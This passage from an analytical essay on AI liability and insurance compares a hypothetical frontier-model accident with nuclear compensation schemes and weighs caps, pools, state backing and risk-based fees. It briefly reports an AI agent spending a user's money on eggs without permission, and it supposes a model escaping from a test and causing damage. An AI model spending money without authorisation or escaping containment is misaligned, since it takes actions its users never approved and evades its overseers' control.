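Insurers already cover some AI losses, often unintentionally. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes between risks that policies explicitly cover, risks they exclude, and "silent" exposures, where the wording leaves coverage unclear. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for example, a general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far.

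Many of those harms are small. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) describes an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Insurers at Lloyd's of London have started selling policies for financial losses from faulty AI tools such as chatbots. They can price these losses because each one is limited and they rarely affect many customers at once.

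An accident involving a frontier AI model is much harder to insure, because a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers have added more exclusions as AI losses have grown. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but that exclusion does little harm because Price-Anderson provides separate cover. AI exclusions are spreading before any similar cover exists. A hospital could find that neither its own insurer nor the developer's will pay for damage from Heron.

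### A $50 billion accident

Suppose Heron now causes $50 billion in damage, all of it outside country A, where the developer is based. Ten frontier developers belong to a compulsory scheme modelled on the nuclear one. The figures are invented.

The developer's insurer pays the first $1 billion, twice the first layer for an American nuclear site. Each of the ten developers, including Heron's, then pays $1.5 billion into a pool, for a total of $15 billion. Country A pays the next $16 billion, and an international fund financed by member states adds $8 billion. In the second version, the oversight body also pays $1 billion because it left out a required test.

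| Who bears the cost | Body pays nothing | Body pays a capped share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's insurer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Pool of ten developers | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Country A | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| International fund | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Oversight body | $0 | $1 billion |
| Victims | $10 billion | $9 billion |

The scheme covers at least four-fifths of the damage, far more than existing nuclear limits would. The Paris and Brussels minimum would cover less than 4 per cent of $50 billion in damage, and the American limit for one reactor would cover about a third.

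The body's share helps victims only because the damage exhausts every other source of compensation. If the damage were $30 billion, as in the original example, the insurer and the pool would pay $16 billion and country A would pay the remaining $14 billion. A $1 billion payment from the body would reduce A's bill to $13 billion without giving the hospitals any more money. A could still fairly ask for that payment, since the body had skipped the test.

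Even in the larger accident, members could help victims as much by adding $1 billion to the international fund as by charging the body. The same governments would pay either way, but with the fund nobody would have to prove that the body had broken a rule. The main reason to charge the body is accountability, because a skipped test would add $1 billion to its members' $8 billion bill.

The pool is less secure than it looks in the table. Price-Anderson limits how much reactor owners must pay each year. If the pool similarly limited each developer's payments to $300 million a year, it would need five years to raise the $15 billion. Country A could advance the money, but at 4 per cent interest the delay would cost it about $1.6 billion in today's money. If Heron's developer went bankrupt, the other nine would owe only $13.5 billion in total. And if the oversight body paused frontier development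 after the accident, all ten developers could lose income just when their payments were due.

### Whether a cap subsidises risk

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the full cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a reliable source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly.

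The $50 billion example partly supports the critics. In the original Heron accident, the developer could pay $8 billion from its assets and insurance. Here its insurer pays $1 billion and the developer pays $1.5 billion into the pool, so the cap protects $5.5 billion that victims could have claimed. If there were no cap and the body paid nothing, victims' uncompensated losses would fall from $10 billion to $4.5 billion.

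Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. A cap well above the developer's likely assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore give victims more than unlimited liability without insurance. This is a good argument for a high cap, but not for a low one like the cap in the example. Insurers offer only $500 million for a nuclear site, so most of the money under a high cap would have to come from a pool or the state.

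Germany's nuclear law suggests a way to avoid choosing between unlimited liability and affordable insurance. It doesn't cap the operator's liability, but it limits the financial security the operator must hold, which makes that security insurable. Trout's warning that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap holds if a developer has to insure its entire liability. Under the German rule, the developer would insure a fixed sum and risk its own assets for the rest. An AI treaty could adopt this rule, and investors would then have more to lose from a careless developer than under a cap.

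A pool can also weaken each member's incentive to be careful, because the other members pay most of the cost of any one member's accident. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that uses up the pool. If one of them halves its own risk, it saves itself an expected $3.75 million a year in pool payments and the other nine a combined $34 million or so. The other nine would therefore have good reason to press for inspections of any careless member, as nuclear companies do through their self-regulating body.

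### Whether states would provide the backing

Most governments have avoided promising unlimited public money, even for nuclear accidents. Argentina is unusual in listing unlimited public funds once insurance runs out. Canada would pay only if its parliament approved the money. Governments would probably be no more willing to make unlimited commitments for AI.

Trout replies that governments are exposed anyway. After a disaster, they can't credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an important industry, so they might as well charge for the protection beforehand. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that country A would have to pay its full $16 billion, a fair charge would be $160 million a year, or $16 million from each of the ten developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that a government could demand security measures and transparency in return.

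That paper also notes that Price-Anderson has earned the American government a modest profit. The profit is weak evidence that the charges were high enough, since the government has never had to pay for a large accident at a commercial plant. The charges did little to improve safety. Trout explains that the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

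A rich country could afford A's $16 billion, but a poor country that hosted one large developer could not. Tran warns that high compulsory minimums could shut poorer countries out of a treaty. Letting each country choose its own limit instead produces very uneven protection. The Philippines, for example, still caps a nuclear operator's liability at $5 million.

### Models without a single operator

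Channelling works for nuclear power because a reactor stays in one place and has one licence holder. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, modify it or remove its safeguards. In response to critics who say that AI lacks the central control and physical limits of nuclear weapons, *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with civilian power plants instead. But open-weight models also lack the central control and physical limits of power plants.

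The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the original developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives for five years after release. All the frontier developers that contributed to the harmful version would be jointly liable. Nuclear law has a partial precedent. Price-Anderson also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, so the operator remains responsible for its material after someone else has taken it.

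The bill leaves several gaps. The word "foreseeable" would bring back some of the arguments that strict liability is meant to avoid. After five years, victims would have to rely on other laws, even if copies of the model were still in use. The bill covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 1/25 of that. A small company that modified such a model would normally fall below the threshold too, so there might be nobody liable under the bill.

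A guarantee fund could compensate victims in these cases because it wouldn't need to identify a responsible developer. Developers could pay into it when they released a model's weights. But developers that gave their models away might have little revenue to contribute, and those that sold access to closed models would object to paying for accidents they couldn't control.

### Paying before any harm occurs

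Compensation cannot work if an accident kills everyone, or destroys the courts and governments it depends on. A developer that expected only this kind of disaster would have no financial reason to fear a lawsuit. Two proposals would therefore make developers pay before such a disaster happens.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a small accident resembles one too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a model escapes from a test and causes $10 million in damage, and the court finds a one in 10,000 chance that the same failure could have caused a $5 trillion disaster. The developer would owe another $500 million. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that judges and juries would estimate these probabilities badly, that such damages might violate the US Constitution, and that small accidents that warn of larger ones might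 be hard to find. Developers might also decide that spending on good lawyers was a better investment than spending on safety.

Trout prefers a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it used and the estimated risk of disaster. The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

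The survey uses a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates a risk and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted, so they earn the most by answering honestly if enough of the others do too. Developers would still want to lower their own fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting its fee and making sure that most of the experts are independent.

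The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that several developers supported. To set a project's total funding, a formula adds the square roots of the developers' contributions and squares the result. If three developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $9 million, including $6 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $3 million, the government would add nothing. The formula rewards research that is useful to the whole industry, although developers could cheat by agreeing to fund each other's projects.

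The fee can cover even the risk of extinction, because developers pay it in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on an estimate of that risk. If the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a one in a million chance of extinction would mean a fee of $8 billion per training run. At one in 100 million, the fee would be $80 million. Experts who all considered extinction very unlikely could easily disagree by that much, and there are no past disasters to check their estimates against. A leading developer would probably pay $80 million and carry on, but a fee of $8 billion would be close to a ban.
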